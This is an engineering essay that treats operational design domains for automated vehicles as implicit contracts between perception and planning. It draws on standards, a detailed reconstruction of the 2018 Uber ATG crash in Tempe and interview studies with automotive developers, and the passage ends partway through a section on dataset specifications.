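# Operational design domains as implicit coverage contracts between perception and planning

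## Operational design domains and what a planner assumes about perception

An operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a developer may restrict a vehicle to certain roads, to daytime or to dry weather, and has since spread to aviation, railways and farm machinery. Regulators, test engineers and buyers use the ODD to learn where a vehicle may drive. The vehicle's designers also use it implicitly, in place of a statement about where the vehicle's sensing can be trusted.

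The software of an automated car usually separates perception from planning. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into estimates of objects, free space and the car's own position. Much of it now consists of neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of programming by rule. The planner, which here includes the control software that steers and brakes, uses those estimates to choose a path and a speed. It has no other view of the road, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the planner computes a path as if the lane were empty.

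Suppose a developer permits a car to drive itself in daylight and light rain. On a wet afternoon, the car approaches a crossing at 40 km/h. The conditions satisfy the ODD, and the speed is safe as long as perception detects any pedestrian in the road early enough for the car to stop. Whether it does depends on the detector and its training images. The ODD affects detection only if someone made sure to train and test the detector on everything the ODD permits.

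### What an ODD document lists

The definition in general use comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of particular traffic or roadway characteristics. The standard's examples include a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the highway feature continues to operate using a digital map and the vehicle ahead, and it requests a human takeover only if they stay faded for longer. The boundary of an ODD is therefore less sharp than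 the word "domain" suggests, because a note in the standard leaves the driving system to determine when a passing change in weather or markings calls for a fallback.

Later standards provide terms for filling in the definition. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft of what became ISO 34503, sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). The draft defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. It also allows one condition to depend on another. For example, a car may be allowed to drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification with the same main headings, includes details such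 as school zones, slip roads, slopes, the radius of curves, and places where tall buildings block the positioning signal.

Engineers increasingly write the list as a file that software can check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses a configuration language from Apple. Its sample file gives a lane width of 2.8 metres within a permitted range of 2.7 to 3.2, sets clear lane markings to "true" and blurred ones to "false", and will not compile until the author chooses right-hand or left-hand traffic. The standards association ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a common exchange format for such files, in April 2025.

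For the car at the crossing, the operational design domain might specify daylight, rainfall under 2.5 mm/h and speeds up to 40 km/h. Such a list does not cover detection distance, missed pedestrians or position errors. J3016 includes detecting objects and events in the driving task, in a separate clause, but gives no figure for it.

The ISO draft describes the ODD as the conditions in which a system is designed to operate *safely*. This is a statement of intent about the whole vehicle. Although one could argue that it already implies the promise, it does not specify what perception must contribute, such as how far away the detector must find a pedestrian in drizzle.

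### The contract that nobody wrote

Engineers who build a system from separately developed parts often describe each part by a contract. The contract states an assumption *A* about the part's inputs and a guarantee *G* about its outputs. The part's developer claims only that *A* implies *G*. For example, a brake supplier might guarantee a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, assuming that hydraulic pressure stays above a given level. If the pressure drops below that level and the car stops late, the supplier has not violated the contract.

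Two components are compatible when the upstream component's guarantee implies the downstream component's assumption. In a car, perception's guarantees must be at least as strong as the planner's assumptions about perception. Engineers can then verify each component separately and check that the guarantee implies the assumption, instead of analysing the whole system at once.

We can calculate what the planner needs from perception using the car's stopping distance. Suppose the planner takes half a second to react and the wet road allows braking at 5 metres per second squared. A car travelling at speed *v* covers *v* × 0.5 metres before it brakes and *v*² / (2 × 5) metres while it brakes. From 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the total is 18 metres. The car therefore stops in time if perception reports every pedestrian in the road from 25 metres away and misplaces them by no more than 2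 metres. From 60 km/h the total is 36 metres, so the same perception is not good enough.

The planner's designer thus relies on a statement of this form:

*If present conditions lie in the ODD, then perception error is at most ε.*

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest error the planner tolerates, with late and missing detections counted as errors. The coverage assumption is the planner's unstated premise that perception works acceptably everywhere inside the ODD. It can be read as a contract in which the ODD is the assumption and the error bound is the guarantee, though the ODD document contains only the assumption. "Implicit contract" is a description of this relation between perception and planning, not an established term. In some research systems, engineers have made the contract explicit and proved the bound.

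Planning and perception also need different descriptions of the same scene. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), written by engineers at the supplier Bosch, calls the ODD a relatively high-level semantic description, covering things like weather, road features and kinds of traffic. A perception network, however, receives pixels. In the paper's example of a single intersection, a description for planning can leave out how things look and include only the lanes, lights and road users, while a description for perception must add illumination, colour and texture. An ODD is closer to the planning description, yet the planner relies on it to draw a conclusion about perception.

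### Three sets of inputs

Testing the coverage assumption requires representing weather and pixels in the same space. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) does this by starting with the set of all possible inputs to a network (for a camera, all possible images) and defining three subsets of it.

- **Inputs permitted by the ODD** are the images a camera could record in conditions that satisfy the document.
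- **In-distribution inputs** resemble the data on which engineers trained the model. Formally, they come from the same probability distribution as the training set.
- **Model scope** is the set of inputs on which a given model's output is in fact acceptable.

Nobody can list the model scope of a working detector, because that would require the right answer for every possible image. Two networks trained on identical data will have different scopes. The scope also depends on what counts as acceptable, so it shrinks when the car's speed rises from 40 to 60 km/h, even though the network is unchanged.

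In these terms, the coverage assumption is that the permitted inputs all lie inside the model scope. The usual argument for it is that developers collect training data to represent the ODD and networks do well on inputs that resemble their training data, so the network should do well throughout the ODD. Dario and colleagues draw the in-distribution set inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend that developers specify the domain and then gather data to match, but they note that they chose this nesting and that in theory the two sets are unrelated. Even the recommended practice gives the planner less than it needs. The planner needs the data to fill the ODD, which is a far stronger condition than every training image coming from inside it, and needs the network to be right about everything that resembles the data.

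An image can belong to some of the sets but not others in six ways. The examples are for the car permitted to drive in daylight and light rain.

| Permitted by ODD | In-distribution | In model scope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A pedestrian in a grey coat stands before a grey wall in drizzle. The training set holds thousands of similar scenes, and the detector misses her anyway. |
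| Yes | No | No | The team recorded its wet-weather data around midday. Low winter sun now glares off the wet road and hides a pedestrian. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A street has trams of a type that appears nowhere in the data. The detector finds and places them correctly. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The team also recorded at dusk. The detector works well at dusk, but the car may not drive then. |
| No | Yes | No | The data include some heavy rain. The detector learned from it and still loses pedestrians beyond 15 metres. |
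| No | No | Yes | Light snow falls, which the team never recorded and the ODD excludes. The detector has no trouble with the car ahead. |

The low sun and the grey coat both break the coverage assumption, but they call for different remedies. More recording in winter may well fix the failures caused by glare. It is less clear what would fix the failure on the grey coat, since the training data already included similar examples, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can rarely tell why a network fails on familiar inputs. A runtime monitor that rejects everything unlike the training data would sometimes stop the car unnecessarily, because some unfamiliar inputs, like the tram, do no harm in themselves.

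Dario and colleagues set aside successes outside the ODD, reasoning that such images should never reach the network. That is fair for a running car but can mislead in an evaluation. If a test set contains many easy images from dusk, they raise the detector's average score, and a reader who takes that score as a measure of performance in the permitted domain will overestimate the detector.

### Why a complete list does not give coverage

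A developer might try to close the gap by working through each attribute of the ODD. Suppose the list for the example car has eight attributes (sun height, rain rate, road type, road surface, traffic density, type of road user, clothing and background), each with four values. That gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations.

Testers who cannot test every combination of attribute values often cover every pair of values instead. Eight attributes with four values each have 65,536 combinations but only 448 pairs of values, because there are 28 pairs of attributes and each has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values. A single image shows 28 of the 448, one for each pair of attributes, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover every pair. Forty images would represent at most 0.06 percent of the combinations.

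Covering pairs makes sense for ordinary software, where many bugs appear when one or two settings take particular values. But a detector may fail only when three or more conditions occur together. The test set can cover every pairing of low sun, wet asphalt and a dark coat without containing an image that has all three. There are 3,584 triples of values in this small example.

One image per combination would not be enough either. Suppose a tester wants 95 percent confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 1 percent of scenes within one combination. Even if the detector makes no mistakes, the tester needs 299 independent scenes, because a detector with a 1 percent failure rate would get through that many without an error about 5 percent of the time. That comes to about 19.6 million scenes across all the combinations. The tester could need fewer because many combinations are rare or make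 no difference to the network, but would need more if the scenes included successive frames from one drive, which are not independent.

The attributes also leave out conditions that affect perception. Two images may match on all eight values even though in one of them a raindrop on the lens covers the pedestrian's head, or the camera's exposure is still adjusting after an underpass. The way an ODD measures weather can also miss its effect on sensors. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, distinguishes describing rain by its physical properties, such as droplet size and intensity, from describing it by its effect on sensors, such as visibility, and notes that the same weather can affect different sensors differently. Rain of 2 mm/h is within the example car's limit even when the car is following a lorry whose wheels throw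 up heavy spray.

Abrecht and colleagues conclude that it is practically impossible to determine the full set of relevant properties, and that some gap between the collected data and the ODD will always remain. They advise using the ODD to plan data collection, and favoring recordings from varied real traffic over test tracks or simulation so that unspecified details are sampled at random. That seems right. The attribute list is still useful for finding holes in the data, since an empty cell is good evidence of one, but a filled cell is only weak evidence that perception works there.

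### Attributes the document does not mention

An ODD specification also needs a rule for attributes it doesn't mention. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats a specification as a set of statements about attributes, joined by "and". In Shakeri's example, the road type is motorway, no pedestrians are present, and speed is below 60 km/h. Current conditions are in the ODD exactly when every statement is true. Under Shakeri's "permissive assumption", the system permits all values of any attribute the specification omits, so a specification with no statement about road type permits every type of road. This follows from the logic, since statements joined by "and" don't limit a variable that none of them mentions.

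For the example car, the condition "daylight and rain under 2.5 mm/h" is then met on a motorway, on a farm track, in low sun, in lorry spray and on a road covered with wet leaves. Under the coverage assumption, the planner assumes that perception works in all of these situations, although the document mentions none of them. A shorter document, with fewer conditions specified, leaves the planner assuming more.

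A specification may omit a condition for a harmless reason. Shakeri gives the example of smoke, which a designer may leave out because the chosen sensors still work in it. But smoke may also be left out because the vehicle cannot measure it, and a reader of the specification cannot tell which reason applies.

The alternative is a restrictive reading, under which anything not listed lies outside the ODD. Connected Places Catapult observes that this fits the SAE definition better, as nobody is likely to have "specifically designed" a system for a feature they did not foresee. Under a permissive reading, the status of a condition missing from the vocabulary itself is undefined. Skoglund and colleagues choose the restrictive reading for their files. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) uses a mixed rule. An unmentioned attribute is outside the ODD, but mentioning an attribute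 includes all its unmentioned sub-attributes. The ISO draft has the same rule for sub-attributes. An ODD that lists only "rainfall" therefore includes a cloudburst, so the draft requires the developer of a car that can handle only light rain to write that limit down.

The restrictive reading is more cautious in principle, but it is unclear how much it helps a car on the road. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw, which many detection datasets lack, and whose riders a detector would generally classify as pedestrians. Under the restrictive reading, a car that encounters a scooter is outside its ODD if scooters are not listed. To react to that, the car's software would have to recognise the scooter, which the network was not trained to do. The planner instead receives a "pedestrian" and predicts the path of somebody on foot, while any checks of light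 and rain still pass.

Connected Places Catapult explains that if scooters are added to the vocabulary later, an older permissive ODD will allow them by default, although nobody designed the system for them. If the older ODD is restrictive, it will exclude scooters, and testers who use it to select scenarios will leave them out even where the car is going to meet them. Connected Places Catapult concludes that neither reading protects against these errors and that every ODD should be tied to a single version of the vocabulary.

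### Why analysing each component misses the problem

Engineers commonly search for hazards one component at a time, listing the ways each can fail and tracing the effect of each failure on the vehicle. This method is good at finding faults such as a dead camera, a crashed process or a leaking brake line.

This applies to the example car in low sun on a wet road. The camera delivers images at its rated resolution and frame rate. The detector meets its specification of finding 99 percent of the pedestrians in an agreed test set. The planner meets its specification of stopping for every pedestrian whom perception reports at 25 metres or more. The light counts as daylight and the rain measures 1.5 mm/h, so the car is inside its ODD. Perception never reports the pedestrian in the glare, so the car does not brake for her, even though every team can show that its part met its specification.

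A careful analyst would include "detector misses a pedestrian" among the failures and take its rate from the test set. If wet roads in low sun are missing from both the training and test sets, that estimate depends on the coverage assumption in question.

ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards of this kind. Abrecht and colleagues describe its subject as the behaviour of "an otherwise fault-free system". In the standard's model, a triggering condition (here the glare) activates an insufficiency in a component (a network that never learned from such scenes), which produces an insufficient output (no pedestrian) and may lead to hazardous behaviour (no braking). An insufficient output does not always lead to hazardous behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes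 it for a different sign that also orders them to stop, perception is wrong but the car is still safe. How much an error matters therefore depends on what the planner does with it, and cannot be determined by examining the detector alone.

The coverage assumption therefore has to be tested on perception and planning together. When each component is analyzed separately, no team is responsible for the assumption, because the perception team wrote its specification against a dataset, the planning team wrote one against the detector's output, and the ODD describes roads and weather.

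## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian the software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was running an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes, to a tenth of a second, the perception system's output and how the rest of the software used it. Uber ATG changed the relevant software within months, and another developer later acquired the group.

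In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. This differs from the earlier example of low sun on a wet road, where the detector never reports the pedestrian.

### The last six seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. The woman was crossing on foot from the median on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The software sorted detected objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", meaning unknown.

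| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, the laser scanner) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane | None |
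| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering around her no longer possible; the system detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | An alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
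| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly in the last 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds, the software treated her as "static" and predicted that she would stay where she was, so it planned to pass her on the right, even though she was walking in that direction.

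The system first determined that it needed to brake hard for her 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop within its own braking limits. Uber ATG had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. Stopping from 43 mph at that rate takes about 27 metres, and the car was about 22 metres away, based on its recorded speeds. A second limit slowed the build-up of braking, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. With both limits, stopping from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. The car was still nearly 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room for a stop that the software did not class as an emergency.

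### How the class determined the predicted path

The NTSB describes prediction under motion planning in one chapter and as part of perception in another. It makes sense to count it as the first step of planning, because it started from the object class that perception supplied. The software gave each object a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then generated possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where it had already detected the object.

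Two rules kept the software from predicting the path of the woman with the bicycle. When perception changed an object's class, the software dropped the tracking history and handled the object as new. The software also assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. As the woman's class kept changing, the software treated her as a series of stationary objects, each a little further to the right than the last.

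Losing the history was probably only part of the problem. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying her as a bicycle and built up a new history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave the goal of following the lane more weight than a second of evidence that she was crossing it, though the NTSB cautions that its timeline does not list every factor used in prediction.

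The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it had no concept of jaywalking. It could still predict that someone would cross mid-block by extrapolating from their speed, but only while perception kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB writes in one place that the system never classified the woman correctly because she was away from a crosswalk, and elsewhere attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. It is therefore unclear whether the missing crosswalk affected how the system classified her or only the path it predicted for her.

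Prediction depended on perception to classify the pedestrian correctly and keep that classification stable, and perception did neither. The sample contract for the car at the crossing limited only detection distance and position error, and as far as the timeline shows, Uber ATG's perception could have met both limits in Tempe. A contract with only those limits would have missed the damaging error, which was in the classification.

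The "other" label also meant different things in perception and prediction. "Other" is a reasonable output for a classifier that cannot identify an object, and it does no harm if the next step allows for an unknown object that might move. But Uber ATG's prediction step treated objects labeled "other" as ones that would not move.

The car acted immediately when perception found the road clear, but when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber ATG expected perception to raise false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over.

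### Whether the scene lay inside the domain

Uber ATG limited its tests in Tempe to speeds up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways, and excluded heavy rain or snow and roads with accumulated snow. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, lists "all lighting conditions" as permitted, including night. Operators could switch the system on only along routes the company had already mapped, and they were responsible for checking the other conditions.

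The scene met every restriction on the list. The road was dry and had street lighting, the car was below 45 mph, and Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The restrictions include nothing about pedestrians or where they cross, so under Shakeri's permissive reading the scene was inside the domain. The restrictive reading would exclude jaywalkers, but also cyclists, lorries and all other traffic, since none of them are on the list. SAE's wording, "specifically designed to function", gives a third answer, since a system designed with no allowance for jaywalkers was outside its ODD whenever it encountered one.

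The scene seems to have been inside the written domain but outside what the engineers had designed for. People elsewhere at Uber ATG knew about the difference. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to make them watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the car was driving itself. The NTSB concluded that anyone testing in a city should anticipate people crossing mid-block, and that Uber ATG had not adequately managed the risk.

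A stricter document could have banned night driving, which would have kept the car off the road at 9:58 p.m. Darkness may have made classification harder, since the pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. But radar and lidar had detected her well before that, and the rules about goals and history were the same in daylight.

A lower speed limit would have helped more. Uber ATG later resumed testing at no more than 25 mph, and from that speed the car could have stopped in about 16 metres under the old braking limits. The woman began to enter the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. A car at 25 mph covers 17 metres in that time, so in theory it could have stopped just short of her without better perception.

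Writing "no pedestrians outside crosswalks" into the document would have done little on the road because, as with the unlisted scooters, the car would have had to recognise the pedestrian to detect that it had left its domain. The rule might still have kept test routes away from this spot, where signs told people not to cross but a decorative brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath.

Uber ATG could instead have listed jaywalkers as permitted and tested for them. Those tests should have exposed the missing goal, but perhaps not the lost history. The software might have classified a dummy without a bicycle as a "pedestrian" throughout, in which case it could have predicted the dummy's path from its speed and passed the test. Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* uses the crash to argue that tightening human-written domains only closes a few more gaps,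 although a lower speed limit would have closed a large one in this case.

### Causes outside perception and planning

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails.

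Uber ATG also relied on the operator to handle whatever the software could not, and the one-second delay in braking was partly meant to give her time to act. But the software alerted her only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then, the system was not designed to brake hard, because Uber ATG allowed hard braking only when it would prevent a collision, not when it would only make one less severe.

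The company lacked other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no safety division. It also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

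The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber ATG's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green finds it inexplicable that the board recognised how repetition reduces vigilance and still named the operator, not Uber, as the probable cause. The objection has force, since Uber chose both the software's limits and the backup for them. But the operator's role also shows that a safe test record is weak evidence of coverage. If the operator had been watching the road, the same software fault would most likely have been recorded in a test log without causing a crash.

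### What followed

When Uber ATG resumed public testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, its software kept an object's history when its classification changed and could treat crossing mid-block as a pedestrian's possible goal. The company had removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and put two people in each car. In Uber ATG's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The company changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show which change mattered most.

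The NTSB's recommendations were mostly about oversight. The board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, to require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) declined to require the assessments, replying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information. NHTSA's voluntary template lists the operational design domain and the detection of objects as separate items.

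The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to Uber ATG as closed in April 2024. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a status page from April 2026, still marks both requests to NHTSA as open with an "unacceptable response". It lists two requests that Arizona require a reviewed application before testing as awaiting a reply. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the federal government was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

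## Interviews with automotive developers on how the domain is written and used

Uber ATG trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its prediction software did not assign jaywalkers a goal. Interviews with engineers at other companies suggest how one team can plan for a condition that another team leaves out. The engineers describe an ODD that several teams write, interpret and revise, sometimes without speaking to each other. Researchers in Gothenburg carried out most of these interview studies.

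### Four problems in defining the domain

*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people who work on automated driving. Seven worked for two suppliers that sell directly to carmakers, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers sorted the statements into themes, and a separate group of three checked the sorting. Four interviewees then voted on the themes, and the paper lists only those that a majority accepted.

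The interviewees had no common way to describe context, meaning the whole situation in which a system operates. Most saw the ODD as a representation of the context, but two treated them as the same thing. All 13 accepted SAE's definition of the ODD, but most called it incomplete, mainly because it leaves out what the vehicle's own sensors and actuators can do. A planner needs that information. The interviewees also lacked terms for conditions not expressed as numbers, so it was unclear what "good weather conditions" covered. The ISO draft of the same year gives figures for some of these conditions, which helps a carmaker and a supplier agree on a text.

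Companies also derive the ODD in different ways. One interviewee's team started with a use case, a short description of what the system should do, and wrote the ODD from the circumstances in which that use case would arise. Another team started with a provisional ODD, derived use cases from it, and adjusted both until they matched, widening the ODD as it learned what the system could do. The first team's ODD lists conditions the product has to handle, while the second's partly reflects what the system has been able to handle. The finished documents may look identical, so a planning engineer cannot tell how much evidence about perception supports them.

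Interviewees also complained that teams do not record their assumptions about the context as assumptions, so later readers take them for facts. A typical assumption is that a measured quantity changes linearly. Heyn and colleagues add that machine learning developers, by selecting training and validation data, limit a model to the context in those data, often implicitly. The dataset then defines a second, undocumented domain.

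Companies often define the ODD without function developers, the engineers who implement features such as adaptive cruise control. The people who write the requirements often have no direct contact with the developers who implement them. As a result, developers may misread the context, and the people who define the ODD may include a condition that any developer would have known to be difficult. Some changes of context are discovered only during development, and interviewees said there was often no feedback loop for checking whether such a change was acceptable.

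### Using the domain to find missing data

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 people between December 2021 and April 2022 for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. A companion paper on the same interviews, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), reports that the participants came from three carmakers, a supplier and a company that labels training images. At least three researchers coded each transcript together, starting from the interview questions and adding topics as they arose, and a second group reviewed the coding. The team then discussed its findings with practitioners at a workshop.

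The ODD came up in all seven interviews. One use was to sort camera images by the conditions it lists and see which conditions have too few images. One interviewee said that if the model performs badly in part of the ODD, such as at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from that part.

Some listed conditions are still hard to find. The same interviewee gave the example of animals. A team has to "mine" its recordings for the few frames that contain an animal and have them annotated before training on them. If the team searches with its current detector, it may overlook the animals that the detector already misses. Interviewees used simulation for rare cases, but they said that teams struggle to gather enough real data on such cases to make the simulation realistic.

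One participant's team needed to know whether its images showed "enough variety of children" as well as enough children, but it had no agreed measure of variety. The participant asked whether to measure coverage of child pedestrians by their size in the image, their surroundings or something else.

### Specifying training data and monitors

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed eight people from industry and two academics who had previously worked in industry. Two interviewers spoke to each person for 60 to 90 minutes. The team sorted 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors into 17 themes, which it discussed with a focus group of 13. The article describes the interviewees as automotive practitioners. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training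 data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, adds telecommunications to that description. The five companies included a telecoms network firm and a maker of industrial cameras, so some of the answers may not concern cars.

Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements for data variety and criteria for completeness were lacking. One recalled being told to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Some teams selected data by "grown habits" that nobody had properly documented.

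A vague data requirement also makes runtime checks harder to write. In the article's example, engineers require a minimum brightness in the training images and turn that requirement into a monitor that raises an alarm when the camera image is too dark. They could not turn a requirement for "varying weather" into a monitor in the same way. The brightness monitor would miss the glare in the running example, since low sun makes an image brighter. Four interviewees added that they could see only a network's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not disclose the details.

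A table in the article lists one theme as the design domain depending on the available data, while a diagram shows data requirements depending on the design domain. This may be a slip, but practitioners do work in both directions. A safety engineer in the group interviews described a loop in which the team finds conditions that trigger problems and limits the function until the remaining problems are acceptable, then calls those limits the ODD. A domain written this way contains more information about perception than one copied from a product plan, but only about the problems that testing has exposed.

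### How far the interviews can be trusted

Interviews are good for finding problems in practice, because engineers can describe a missing handover or an ambiguous instruction that never appears in a test report. Interviews cannot establish how often these problems occur or what harm they cause. "Six of ten" means that six people raised a subject, and the other four may have had the same problem. The interviewers also did not compare the companies' ODDs with their datasets or link a data problem to a crash. Researchers have measured a mismatch between an ODD and a dataset for runway detection.

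The studies are also not fully independent of one another. Several share authors, two use the same 19 participants, and the researchers often recruited through their own contacts. Many of the interviews predate the current standards for describing an ODD, so complaints about missing vocabulary may be outdated. The difficulty of judging coverage, however, came up again in 2026 in interviews by a different team.

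### Following low sun on a wet road

In the running example, a car driving at up to 40 km/h relies on perception to find every pedestrian from 25 metres away, including when low sun glares off a wet road.

An ODD can permit low sun on a wet road without mentioning it. A camera engineer would probably think of glare, but *Setting AI in context* suggests that camera engineers may have no part in writing the ODD. The people who wrote the ODD may also have assumed ordinary daylight without stating it.

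The next step is the data order. An interviewee in the companion paper by Heyn and colleagues said that the team wrote Word documents describing the distribution and quantity of data to collect. Suppose such a document requires 20 percent of the images to be taken in rain. A contractor could meet that requirement with rain images taken only around midday. If the document also required "10 percent in low sun", the contractor could still record low sun on dry roads and rain under cloud, so the document has to require images that combine rain and low sun.

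If the recordings do include the glare, annotators still have to label it. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about the instructions that annotators receive. One interviewee said that annotators differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark "only visible parts". In the glare, one might draw a box around the pedestrian's legs, another might guess at her whole outline, and a third might leave her out. Teams often revised their instructions only after annotators had run into such cases, which left older and newer labels inconsistent. Some teams also halved the rate of manual review to save money, and misclassified objects remained in the unchecked data.

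The group interviews support this concern. One participant said that hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently and given the same type of object different classes, and that this mattered more than a box being two pixels off. Practitioners at the validation workshop ranked consistency as the most pressing annotation problem, though with only about five of 31 votes. Inconsistent labels are especially harmful if they enter the test set. If annotators leave out pedestrians they cannot make out, the test does not penalize a detector for missing them.

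Testers may not include the condition at all. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners used the ODD to plan tests, but reported no established method for deciding when scenarios cover enough. Time and equipment also limited how much they could test. Two practitioners described lighting, shadows and similar effects as costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation, and the researchers note that a simulator good enough to test a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. The example car could therefore pass thousands of simulated crossings without ever being tested with sun glare in the camera.

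Someone has to turn "every pedestrian from 25 metres" into requirements on the detector, the data and the labels, and finally into the planner's settings. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees could estimate how accurate a function had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on software other people write. The interviewee said that things easily get lost with "so many translations on the way".

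Test results also have to reach the planner. Suppose tests show that the detector finds pedestrians in low sun only from 15 metres. The 2-metre position error leaves the car 13 metres to stop. With the reaction time and braking used earlier, its speed *v* must satisfy 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 ≤ 13, which gives about 9.2 metres per second, or 33 km/h. If the result stays in the perception team's report, the planner will keep driving at 40 km/h. The evidence is thinnest for this step, since none of the studies traces how a measured detection range reaches a planner's settings.

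### Linking the ODD to the dataset

One proposal is to systematically derive the data order from the ODD. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, describe a dataset specification from the French research programme Confiance.ai. Engineers turn the ODD into a list of attributes, record their values for every data sample, and use the attributes as the dimensions for data collection. The specification also states which elements are mandatory and how to verify them.

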